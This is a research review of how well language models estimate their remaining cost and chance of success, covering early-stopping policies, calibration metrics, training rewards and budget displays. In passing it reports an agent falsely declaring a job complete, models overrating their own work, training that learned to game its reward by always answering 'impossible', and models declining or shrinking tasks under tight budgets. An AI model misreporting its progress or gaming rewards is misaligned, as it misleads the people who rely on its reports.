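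The comparison is less favourable for tokens. Ouyang and colleagues replayed partial SWE-bench runs to GPT-5.4 and asked how many tokens remained, this time including reread text. Its estimates were off by 126,000 tokens on average. Always answering with the median from past runs, however far the agent had got, was off by 130,000. GPT-5.4 therefore beat the constant answer by only 3%, compared with 15% for its forecasts before the work. The outside predictor was off by 80,000, so a much better estimate was possible from the record of the run and past runs.

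In repeated runs on four sets of tasks, the 90% ranges the model gave partway through contained 77.0% of outcomes, up from 52.7% for those it gave at the start.

### Stopping when the model answers "impossible"

Acting on late or uncertain warnings can still save money. Lin and colleagues used the replayed answers to simulate ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible". The table gives the percentage of tokens this would have saved on failing runs.

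| Model | All environments | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 30.5 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7 | 50.7 | 0.0 | 48.0 | 70.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6 | 45.2 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8 | 7.0 | 19.4 | 12.8 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2 | 29.1 | 3.5 | 10.8 | 41.9 |

The savings can be this large even when models recognise failure late. The policy acts on the first "impossible", even if the model would have returned to "feasible" a turn later, whereas the finding that recognition comes late is based on all the answers.

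According to the paper, the policy lowers the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The tables don't include this loss, and the Warehouse results cast doubt on the figure. In Warehouse, GPT-5.2's answers would have stopped all 64 failing runs and saved 90.9% of their tokens, which is about the share left after the first of eleven or twelve turns. Yet its feasibility score on the first turn was 35.0%, hardly better than always giving the same answer. These figures suggest that the model answered "impossible" after the first turn in nearly every run, including those that met their targets. If so, the policy would have stopped almost all the successful runs too.

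This is hard to see from the paper's false-abort rates. For GPT-5.2 on Warehouse, the rate is 13.8%, or 176 false alarms in 1,279 answers, but the 1,279 appear to include answers about failing runs, which can't produce a false alarm. The rate is also per answer, while one false alarm is enough to end a run. Ruan and colleagues point out that two checks that each let 98% of successful runs continue may together let only 96% continue. Ten independent checks of this kind would let 82% continue.

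The SWE-bench results are more encouraging. None of the five models raised a false alarm, and four of them would have saved between 19.5% and 50.7% of the tokens on failing runs. However, the researchers sampled only 512 answers per model, out of as many as 3,715, so they may have missed false alarms at other turns. Each model also had only 18 to 40 failing runs.

These savings do not include the cost of the checks. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive a break-even rule for any policy of stopping runs early. The cost per solved task falls only if g > m + r, where g is the share of the total running cost that stopping avoids, m is the cost of the checks as a share of the same total, and r is the share of successful runs stopped by mistake. If failing runs account for half of all spending and the policy saves 40% of their cost, g is 20%. With r at 5%, the checks must cost less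 than 15% of the cost of the runs themselves.

Liang and colleagues included two models that judged their own coding runs in separate requests, based on the last three steps. Their policy stopped a run when the model's stated chance of failure passed a threshold. The table shows the change in cost per solved task and the share of otherwise successful runs that the policy did not stop.

| Model judging its own runs | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
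|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +8.4%, 90.8% kept | 0.0%, 87.5% kept |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +10.3%, 97.5% kept | −29.0%, 83.2% kept |

Self-monitoring had a net benefit only for Sonnet on the Pro tasks, where running the agent to the end cost more. Even there, it stopped about one in six runs that would have succeeded.

Stopping a run early can also discard useful work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) notes that failing runs often contain sound intermediate steps, so it combines early stopping with a restart.

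### Training a model to estimate

To test whether models lack the ability to estimate, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on an easier version of Sokoban with one box. They used supervised fine-tuning on 794 questions with correct answers, in which the range extended a set distance either side of the true value. They then trained some versions with reinforcement learning, which rewarded narrow ranges that contained the true value. Half the test questions came from feasible cases. "Midpoint error" in the table is the median distance between the range's midpoint and the true value, as a share of the true value.

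| Training | Feasibility correct | Ranges containing truth | Midpoint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 10.5% | 66% |
| Supervised, ±10% | 90.3% | 26.3% | 45% |
| Supervised, ±30% | 91.1% | 37.4% | 54% |
| Supervised, ±30%, then reinforcement | 90.0% | 46.8% | 28% |
| Supervised, ±100 tokens | 90.5% | 52.6% | 43% |
| Supervised, ±100 tokens, then reinforcement | 90.3% | 13.2% | 178% |
| Supervised, ±1,000 tokens | 90.0% | 89.5% | 170% |
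| Reinforcement only | 50.0% | 0.0% | – |

Because supervised training alone raised feasibility accuracy to about 90%, Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had this ability and only needed calibration. The evidence for this is weak. The untrained model scored below the 50% that a constant answer would get, probably because many of its answers were in an unusable format. Training fixed the format, but the 794 examples with correct answers could also have taught the model how to judge the puzzles. A rule based only on the number of tokens already used would be a useful comparison, since failing runs may be longer.

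On one puzzle, the ranges from one trained version contained the truth 47% of the time. The paper describes this as the limit, but several versions with wider ranges did better. The difficulty is giving ranges that are both narrow and correct, and the reward favours narrow ranges over reliable ones. The same kind of training reached 56.7% on Search-R1, 78.5% for spending in Warehouse, and 0% on SWE-bench, where almost half the answers had the wrong format. Trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their score when moved to a different task.

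Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage failed because of how the reward worked. A correct "impossible" scored 0.2, and a range that missed the true value scored 0. Half the cases were impossible, so always answering "impossible" scored 0.1 on average, about five times the untrained model's score. Two versions learned to do this, and a third learned to write a single number where the task required a range.

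### Estimates made during live work

Replay keeps the rest of the run fixed, whatever the model answers. In live work, the estimate may enter the context and change what the agent does next. The agent may adjust its work to match its own estimate, as with length forecasts, or cut its checks short as the limit approaches. Replay can't measure either effect, or show whether an agent would give a warning without being asked.

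The published results also don't test for privileged access, because every model estimated only its own runs. Giving one model's records to another would test for it with little change to the protocol.

A live experiment with newer models suggests that replay alone doesn't explain the optimism. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, 100 tasks in simulated homes and offices. Before acting in each round, the model reported its progress and forecast which task requirements it would meet before its rounds ran out. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier work. The researchers didn't ask the models about cost.

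The models changed their forecasts between rounds only 12.5% of the time, and 90.9% of the unchanged forecasts predicted complete success. Revisions usually made the forecasts much more accurate. Over a run, predicted completion fell towards actual completion, but it was still generally too high at the end.

Some of this optimism arose because the models misjudged what had already happened. On a task that required eating bread, one model ate an aubergine and reported progress with 96% confidence. After the simulator made another model drop a mop it had picked up, that model reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed. When models revised their forecasts after wrongly reporting progress, predicted completion rose by an average of 30.6 percentage points, while forecast accuracy fell by 27.3.

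## Confidence in an answer or a finished task

A user can check a forecast of 5,000 tokens against the usage log for a single job. Checking a 70% chance of success takes many jobs that were given that same probability, because three in ten should fail even if the estimate is correct. To measure a success rate near 80% to within five percentage points, for example, a user needs about 250 jobs.

### Scoring stated probabilities

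In an invented example, a model answers 20 questions and gives each answer one of three probabilities.

| Stated probability | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 70% | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 30% | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The average stated probability is 74.5% and 65% of the answers are correct, so the model is overconfident by 9.5 points on average. The last four answers were correct more often than the model stated, which offsets part of its overconfidence on the others. The expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this offset by averaging the absolute size of each group's gap, weighted by the group's share of the answers. Here it is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 20 = 17.5 points, or 0.175.

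The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A wrong answer adds 0.90 to the sum if the stated probability is 95%, and 0.09 if it is 30%. The model scores 0.236, slightly worse than the 0.228 it would get by stating 65% every time. Its probabilities still contain information, because their AUROC, the discrimination measure described at the start, is 0.66 with ties counted as half, where chance is 0.5. A user who learned from past answers to read 95% as 80%, and the two lower values as 50%, would reduce the Brier score to 0.205.

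Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, warn that differences in accuracy distort comparisons of models by ECE or Brier score. Suppose two models always state 100% confidence. If one is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.40, although neither model's stated confidence helps a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

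Researchers estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, from a confidence score it writes, or from agreement among its repeated answers.

The first method multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If a model gives "George" 90% and then "Washington" 95%, the answer gets 85.5%. The result can be too low when several wordings of the same answer split the probability. It tends to be too high in reasoning models. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a model has usually reached an answer in its reasoning, so it writes the final tokens with near certainty even if the reasoning was wrong.

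A researcher can ask any model to state its confidence as a number, even if the provider keeps the model's token probabilities private. Another way to measure confidence is agreement, where the researcher runs the same question several times. If seven of ten runs give the same answer, that answer's confidence is 70%. This takes ten times as much compute as a single run, and it gives a wrong answer 100% confidence when the model makes the same mistake every time.

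The meaning of a confidence figure also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning that it can solve the question from its confidence afterwards in a particular answer.

### Early results with token probabilities

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights, most of them not trained to follow instructions. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers read the probability the model assigned to each answer letter. The largest model was well calibrated when it could see all the options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

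For open questions, the model first wrote an answer. The researchers then asked it whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false, and took the probability it assigned to "(A)" as its confidence. With no examples in the prompt, this probability stayed near 50% for typical answers. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model several of its other answers to the same question also helped, mainly when the answers were short. Answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be correct than answers in general.

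The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. They labelled each question with the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct. After training on trivia alone, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.93 on arithmetic and 0.61 on predicting a passage's last word. It was often poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. When two models had similar ability but different training text, each was somewhat better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's. The effect was small, but this kind of comparison is needed to show that models have privileged access to their own knowledge.

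A version trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. With two options, this change turns a probability of 95% into 76%. The training had therefore preserved much of the useful information. These results come from probabilities read directly from the network, and a number the model writes can be much less accurate.

### Stated confidence in newer models

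*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, the newest from 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from a law school entrance test, and underconfident on easy science questions.

One of the sets doesn't need many repeated cases. The model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability. For the one-year range, the models stated an average chance of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. Across all the ranges, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Their accuracy was almost the same (54.2% and 52.8%),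 so the distortion that Yang and colleagues describe can't explain the difference. The chat models included older and smaller ones, but DeepSeek-R1 (0.031) also did much better than DeepSeek-V3 (0.124), the model it is based on.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The last column of the table is the Brier score each model would get by always stating its own overall accuracy, which equals accuracy times one minus accuracy.

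| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 tie for the best score, but more of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score comes from being right more often. Opus 4.6's probabilities improve much more on giving the same probability for every question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities are no better than that constant answer, and Flash-Lite's are worse, although it was one of the newest models in the test. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

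GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort (lower is better). At high effort it was 0.121, which differs from the standard-effort score by less than the usual variation between runs.

Some models are very poorly calibrated. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.726 for Kimi K2, which was right 23.3% of the time. If it had stated 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been 0.767. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best calibrated of the four models they tested.

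### Training for correct answers

Reasoning models typically learn from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore gets a higher reward on average than admitting ignorance, and a wrong answer gets 0 however confident the model is. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models trained this way often stop declining questions and give assertive answers instead.

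Damani and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, one or both of which were sometimes missing. Training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. The trained model's ECE was 0.37, exactly what a model would get if it were right 63% of the time and always stated 100% confidence. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, so it was evidently close to certain about everything. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed, but the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which constant certainty would also produce.

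The researchers then subtracted the squared error of the stated probability q from the reward, so a correct answer receives 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one receives −q². If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, and stating 100% gives 0.20. In general, if an answer has probability p of being correct, stating p gives the highest average reward, which is p². The model therefore also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. With this reward, the ECE fell to 0.03 on the training task and 0.21 on the other sets, and accuracy on the training task was 62.1%.

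Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found the same problem in Qwen3-8B. Training on mathematics with the simple reward raised the model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and worsened its overconfidence. They show that this reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct solution. A model trained towards that point can stay just as certain on a slightly different problem, where that solution is wrong.

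They also found that adding calibration to the reward lowered accuracy, because in an overconfident model a training step that improves either accuracy or calibration tends to harm the other. This is consistent with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns which answers earn the highest reward, not how training reaches them. Ma and colleagues avoided the conflict by rewarding the tokens in the solution for correctness and the tokens that state confidence for calibration. Accuracy then matched that of ordinary training, and the ECE fell to 0.128, from 0.435 in the original model.

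Such training may not need to teach a model much that is new. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that the pretrained model already contains the underlying signal, and that training helps the model translate it into a stated number. All these experiments used small models. Commercial models also go through other kinds of training, which may be why the reasoning models in the life-table test were well calibrated.

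### Predicting success before an attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and had them attempt the tasks separately. They turned reasoning off because a reasoning model could solve a short task before giving its estimate. The prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake.

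Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank the tasks better, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Across companies, better-calibrated models weren't necessarily better at ranking, and most Claude models ranked the tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

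A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine offers of work in a row, with all earlier offers and results in its context. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that half were solvable, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, and accepting only the solvable tasks would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

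By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but every model remained overconfident after repeated failures. The gains came mainly from accepting less work, since the models' ability to rank tasks improved only slightly. A model that declines some offers profits from even a modest ability to tell which tasks it can do. For example, a model that accepts 70% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't earns 20 cents per offer.

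However, the experiment is a weak test of self-knowledge. For most of the models, the solvable tasks were ones that all the tested models had solved, and the rest were ones that all had failed. A model could therefore do well by estimating how hard a task is for models in general, without using any information about its own abilities.

### Decisions based on inflated probabilities

Barkan and colleagues also examined whether the models' decisions made sense given their stated probabilities. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a probability threshold above which a model accepted work and below which it declined. These thresholds predicted nearly all decisions, so the poor results came mainly from the probabilities rather than from how the models used them.

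The thresholds also indicate how heavily a model weighs losses. At the threshold p, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so with profit w and a utility function u,

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a model that starts from zero and accepts offers only when its confidence is above 80% has 0.8 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0. This gives u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this sense, which explains why a small fall in stated confidence could cause a large fall in the number of offers they accepted.

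The prompt may have produced part of this pattern. It told the models to decline any contract on which they weren't confident. It also made them write the probability immediately before the decision, so a model could choose a decision to fit the probability it had just written. A model that accepts 90% of offers also matches a threshold of zero 90% of the time, whatever its reasons. The decisions and stated probabilities are consistent, but asking for each in a separate request would be a stronger test.

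### Confidence during longer work

Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, allowing up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of completing the repair. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four models, all from OpenAI, distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after the first step. The reasoning models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better than the others.

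The Sonnet models' discrimination between repairs that would succeed and those that would fail rose in the early steps, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence first grew quickly on the repairs that would succeed, but later it slowly rose on the failures too. Several Sonnet models' discrimination improved again when they were asked, after submitting, whether their changes had resolved the issue.

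Kaddour and colleagues got their estimates from a fresh agent running on the same model as the agent that did the work. In the first version, the fresh agent gave its estimate before the work began and could read the code but not run it. In the second, it received the finished change and estimated whether it was correct. In the third, it was also told to look for bugs and ways the change could fail before giving an estimate. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. Each cell gives the average estimate, then the AUROC.

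| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 0.53 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 0.64 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |

Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate for finished work, but only 22% passed. Its forecasts before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it. With 100 tasks, these differences are well within the margin of error, but the results show no sign that seeing the finished work helped.

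In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before starting a task, noting that the repair needed the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent read the finished change, wrote that the "logic seems sound" and estimated an 82% chance of success, but the change failed.

Models' estimates partway through a task show that calibration can improve while discrimination does not. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, GPT-5.2 Codex's average estimate fell from 67% to 47% and its ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53.

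### Looking for faults

Asking for faults lowered every model's estimates, but lowering all estimates improves the calibration of any overconfident model. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for changes that passed and changes that failed. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the drops were almost equal, at 11 and 12 points. Rescaling its ordinary estimates with a fitted curve gave an ECE of 0.01, far better than the 0.30 from asking for faults.

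For the other two models, looking for faults seems to have found real problems. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, though the difference between failed and successful tasks is not statistically significant for either model. In one case, an agent had given a one-line addition to a book catalogue's search an 85% chance of success. The agent looking for faults found that another function would still leave the new field out of the results, and gave it 25%. The tests confirmed the failure. A fault-finding review cost $0.52 on average, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one.

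Relying on agreement between models would not have solved the problem. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, with 50% as the cutoff, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

### Better judgement at the end of web research

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, on web research, using two sets of questions about hard-to-find facts and one set of expert questions. The agent stated its confidence at every step, and its confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, much better than in the coding studies. It also beat every measure based on token probabilities. For two of the models, the researchers compared stated confidence with agreement among eight runs. Stated confidence was better on both fact-finding sets but not on the expert questions.

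Halfway through a run, however, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even after 90% of the steps all remained below 0.70. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. Confidence in a line of search that the agent later drops is weak evidence about the final answer, and 87% of runs on one of the fact-finding sets included at least one such change. Confidence was a better guide after the last change than before it. But the steps after the last change are also closer to the end, when the agent has more evidence, so this comparison can't show that the changes are the cause.

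The difference from coding may come from what the agent can check. An agent that finds a person who fits every clue in a question has strong evidence that the answer is right, while a code repair that looks equally complete can still fail a hidden test. If so, a model's final confidence should be most useful on tasks where the work itself produces evidence of success. Li and colleagues recommend using final confidence to decide whether to restart a finished search, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway.

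Training can make earlier estimates more useful. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent on simulated household tasks, scoring its confidence at each step against the final outcome. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without a loss in task success. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones.

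In a related test on recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and output length matched or beat the trained confidence in two of three environments. In the household environment, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the trained confidence.

### Why models are overconfident

Models may learn overconfidence from text, since people are often overconfident and may seldom write that their own work will probably fail. No study here tests this directly. But Damani and colleagues' base model already had an ECE of 0.53 in its stated confidence before any reward training, so rewards can't be the only cause.

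Michael and colleagues describe how stated confidence that follows difficulty only loosely will be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones, even if the model isn't optimistic. A model that states 70% every time is 48 points overconfident when it succeeds 22% of the time and 20 points underconfident when it succeeds 90% of the time. This fits the underconfidence on easy questions and could explain part of the large gaps on SWE-bench Pro, but it can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's 99%.

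The evidence on training rewards is the most direct, because the researchers changed the reward and observed the effect. They found that rewarding models only for correct answers can make them overconfident, but their results don't show how much of the overconfidence in commercial models comes from this.

A model may also overrate its own work. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presented the same answers to six open models as either the model's own or the user's. The models gave up to 26% higher confidence to answers presented as their own, whether or not the answers were correct. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence without retraining.

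This bias can't explain the forecasts made before any work existed, which were also far too high. Kaddour and colleagues looked for it in the reviews by having two models judge each other's changes on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. Kaddour and colleagues describe GPT's higher rating of its own work as self-preference. But both models favoured GPT's changes, which succeeded more often on the full set of tasks, so the ratings may reflect their quality.

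The bias might still matter during long jobs. The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident while judging their own work within the same conversation. When a separate agent read the records of Claude Opus 4.5's runs, its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. The models, tasks and prompts all differed between these results, so the contrast is only suggestive. A proper test would pause a run and ask both the working agent and a separate copy with the full record to estimate the chance of success.

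## Agents that manage a compute budget: displays, outside predictors and self-estimates

An agent with a limit on its tokens, time or money has to decide whether to start a task, how much to give each part or sub-agent, when to stop, and when to ask for more. All of these decisions depend on how much more the task will need and how likely it is to succeed.

### How errors in cost and confidence combine

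In an invented example, success is worth $10. The agent estimates a 70% chance of success at a cost of $2, so it expects to gain 0.7 × $10 − $2 = $5. The true cost is $4, and the true chance is 22%, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate on the hard software repairs described earlier. On average, the agent loses $1.80. The table gives the expected result for each combination of chance and cost.

| | Cost of $2 | Cost of $4 |
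|---|---|---|
| 70% chance | +$5.00 | +$3.00 |
| 22% chance | +$0.20 | −$1.80 |

If the agent corrected only its cost estimate or only its estimated chance of success, it would still expect a gain and start the task. The errors multiply if it keeps trying until it succeeds. It expects to spend $2 / 0.7 = $2.86 per success but actually spends $4 / 0.22 = $18.18 on average, which is more than six times as much and well above the $10 that success is worth.

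The decision to stop works the same way, except that money already spent doesn't matter. If a task is worth $10 and finishing it takes another $2, the agent should continue at a 30% chance of success and stop at 15%, whether it has spent $1 so far or $20. If the agent has $1 left but needs $3 for a 60% chance of success, it should ask for more, because the expected gain from continuing is $6 − $3 = $3. If it doesn't foresee the shortfall, it spends the last dollar and delivers nothing. When sub-agents share a job and every part is necessary, underestimating one part can waste the money spent on all the others.

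### What a meter leaves out

The harness already records every token, and it can display the total or end the run at a limit without any input from the model. This is a good reason not to ask a model how much it has used. But an agent may still need self-knowledge to estimate the work that remains, which the harness's meter doesn't measure. For example, two agents may each have spent $2 when one has only a final test to run and the other has just discovered that its repair broke something else.

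In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave each of ten models three tasks that required planning and involved millions of items, such as finding a stated attribute in 4.77 million product entries. Asking Claude Opus 5 about every entry would have cost about $27,900, so the agent had to build something cheaper, such as a program or a small trained model. It had ten hours and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counted double and cached input tokens counted at a tenth. The agent could check its remaining tokens and time whenever it wanted, and its instructions warned that the harness would end the run at either limit.

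Of the 60 runs, 21 hit the token limit, and eight of those left no output file. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight, although it had only six runs. In one of them, it noted that it needed to monitor the budget, then started a script that called the model on thousands of samples one after another, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. The agent had an accurate meter but apparently hadn't estimated how many tokens the script would use. It could have done so without introspection by multiplying the tokens per call by the number of calls. If one call uses 1,000 tokens, for example, 5,000 calls use the whole 5 million.

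The researchers then repeated the 21 runs without the cutoff. Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the product entries doubled. Some of this improvement could be luck, since the repeated runs included all those that had delivered nothing. Even with the new runs, 47 of the 60 scored clearly lower than the same model did when asked about each item directly, compared with 48 before, so most of the poor results had other causes. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once mistook the 49 lines displayed by a file-reading tool for the whole file, answered those and declared the job complete with almost 4.95 million tokens left.

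### Anthropic's task budgets

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that lets developers set a total number of tokens and automatically inserts a running countdown into Claude's context. The budget covers everything Claude does in response to one user message, which can take many calls. Reasoning, tool commands, tool results and written answers each count once, however often the harness resends them.

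In the guide's example, Claude checks a program for security problems with a budget of 100,000 tokens:

| Call | New tool results | Tokens Claude generates | Budget remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 81,000 |

The countdown doesn't track money, because it leaves out text that is sent again, which providers charge for. In the invented session used earlier to show how a bill builds up, going from 20 calls to 40 would roughly double the tokens taken from the budget, from 38,400 to 78,400, but would multiply the bill by about two and a half, from $0.71 to $1.78.

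The budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. A separate setting, the maximum number of output tokens, cuts off the response when Claude reaches it. But this maximum applies to each call separately, so an agent with a maximum of 10,000 could generate 9,000 tokens in each of 30 calls, or 270,000 in total, without reaching it. A strict limit on a whole job therefore requires the harness to add up the usage and stop the agent.

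Anthropic advises developers to base the budget on logs, not on the model's forecast. It recommends running a sample of tasks without a budget, recording the tokens each one uses, and starting with the amount that only one task in a hundred exceeds. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens. In an earlier 2026 version of the guide, Anthropic warned that a budget clearly too small for a task could make Claude decline the task, reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result.

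The countdown can also mislead the model. The earlier version warned that if a harness subtracts past usage while also resending the full history, the countdown falls too fast and Claude finishes too soon. In the current system, a new user message starts a fresh budget, but the countdown still includes earlier turns while they remain in the context. Task budgets are in beta for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, among others, but Claude Code doesn't support them. The guide gives no figures for how closely the models keep to their budgets.

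### Whether a display improves results

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, measured the effect of a simpler display, Budget Tracker. They limited tool calls instead of tokens, partly because they thought it was often impractical to set an accurate token budget for a task with many steps. After every tool result, the harness shows the model how many calls it has used and how many remain. The model also gets instructions for using these figures. For example, it should send three to five varied searches at once if at least 70% of the budget remains, but a single focused search if less than 30% remains.

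With 100 calls per tool, Budget Tracker raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on all three sets of research questions. The gains were small (1.0 to 2.6 percentage points), and some were within the variation between runs. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hardest set, BrowseComp.

| Version | Limit per tool | Correct | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
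|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| No display | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| No display | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Without the display, raising the limit from 30 to 100 calls hardly changed how much the agent searched, because it usually stopped when it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck. With the display and a limit of 10 calls, the agent matched the accuracy of the 100-call version at 31% lower cost, but it cost 31% more than the plain agent with the same 10-call limit.

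The largest gain came on software repairs. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 calls, Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8% without the display and 55.4% with it, while the number of calls and the token cost stayed almost the same. With a limit of 70, it solved 63.0% without the display and 70.0% with it. Without the display, the agent averaged 46 calls under the limit of 50, so it probably ran out on many tasks before submitting a repair. If so, much of the benefit came from submitting before the calls ran out. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* found no such benefit from telling coding agents their token cap.

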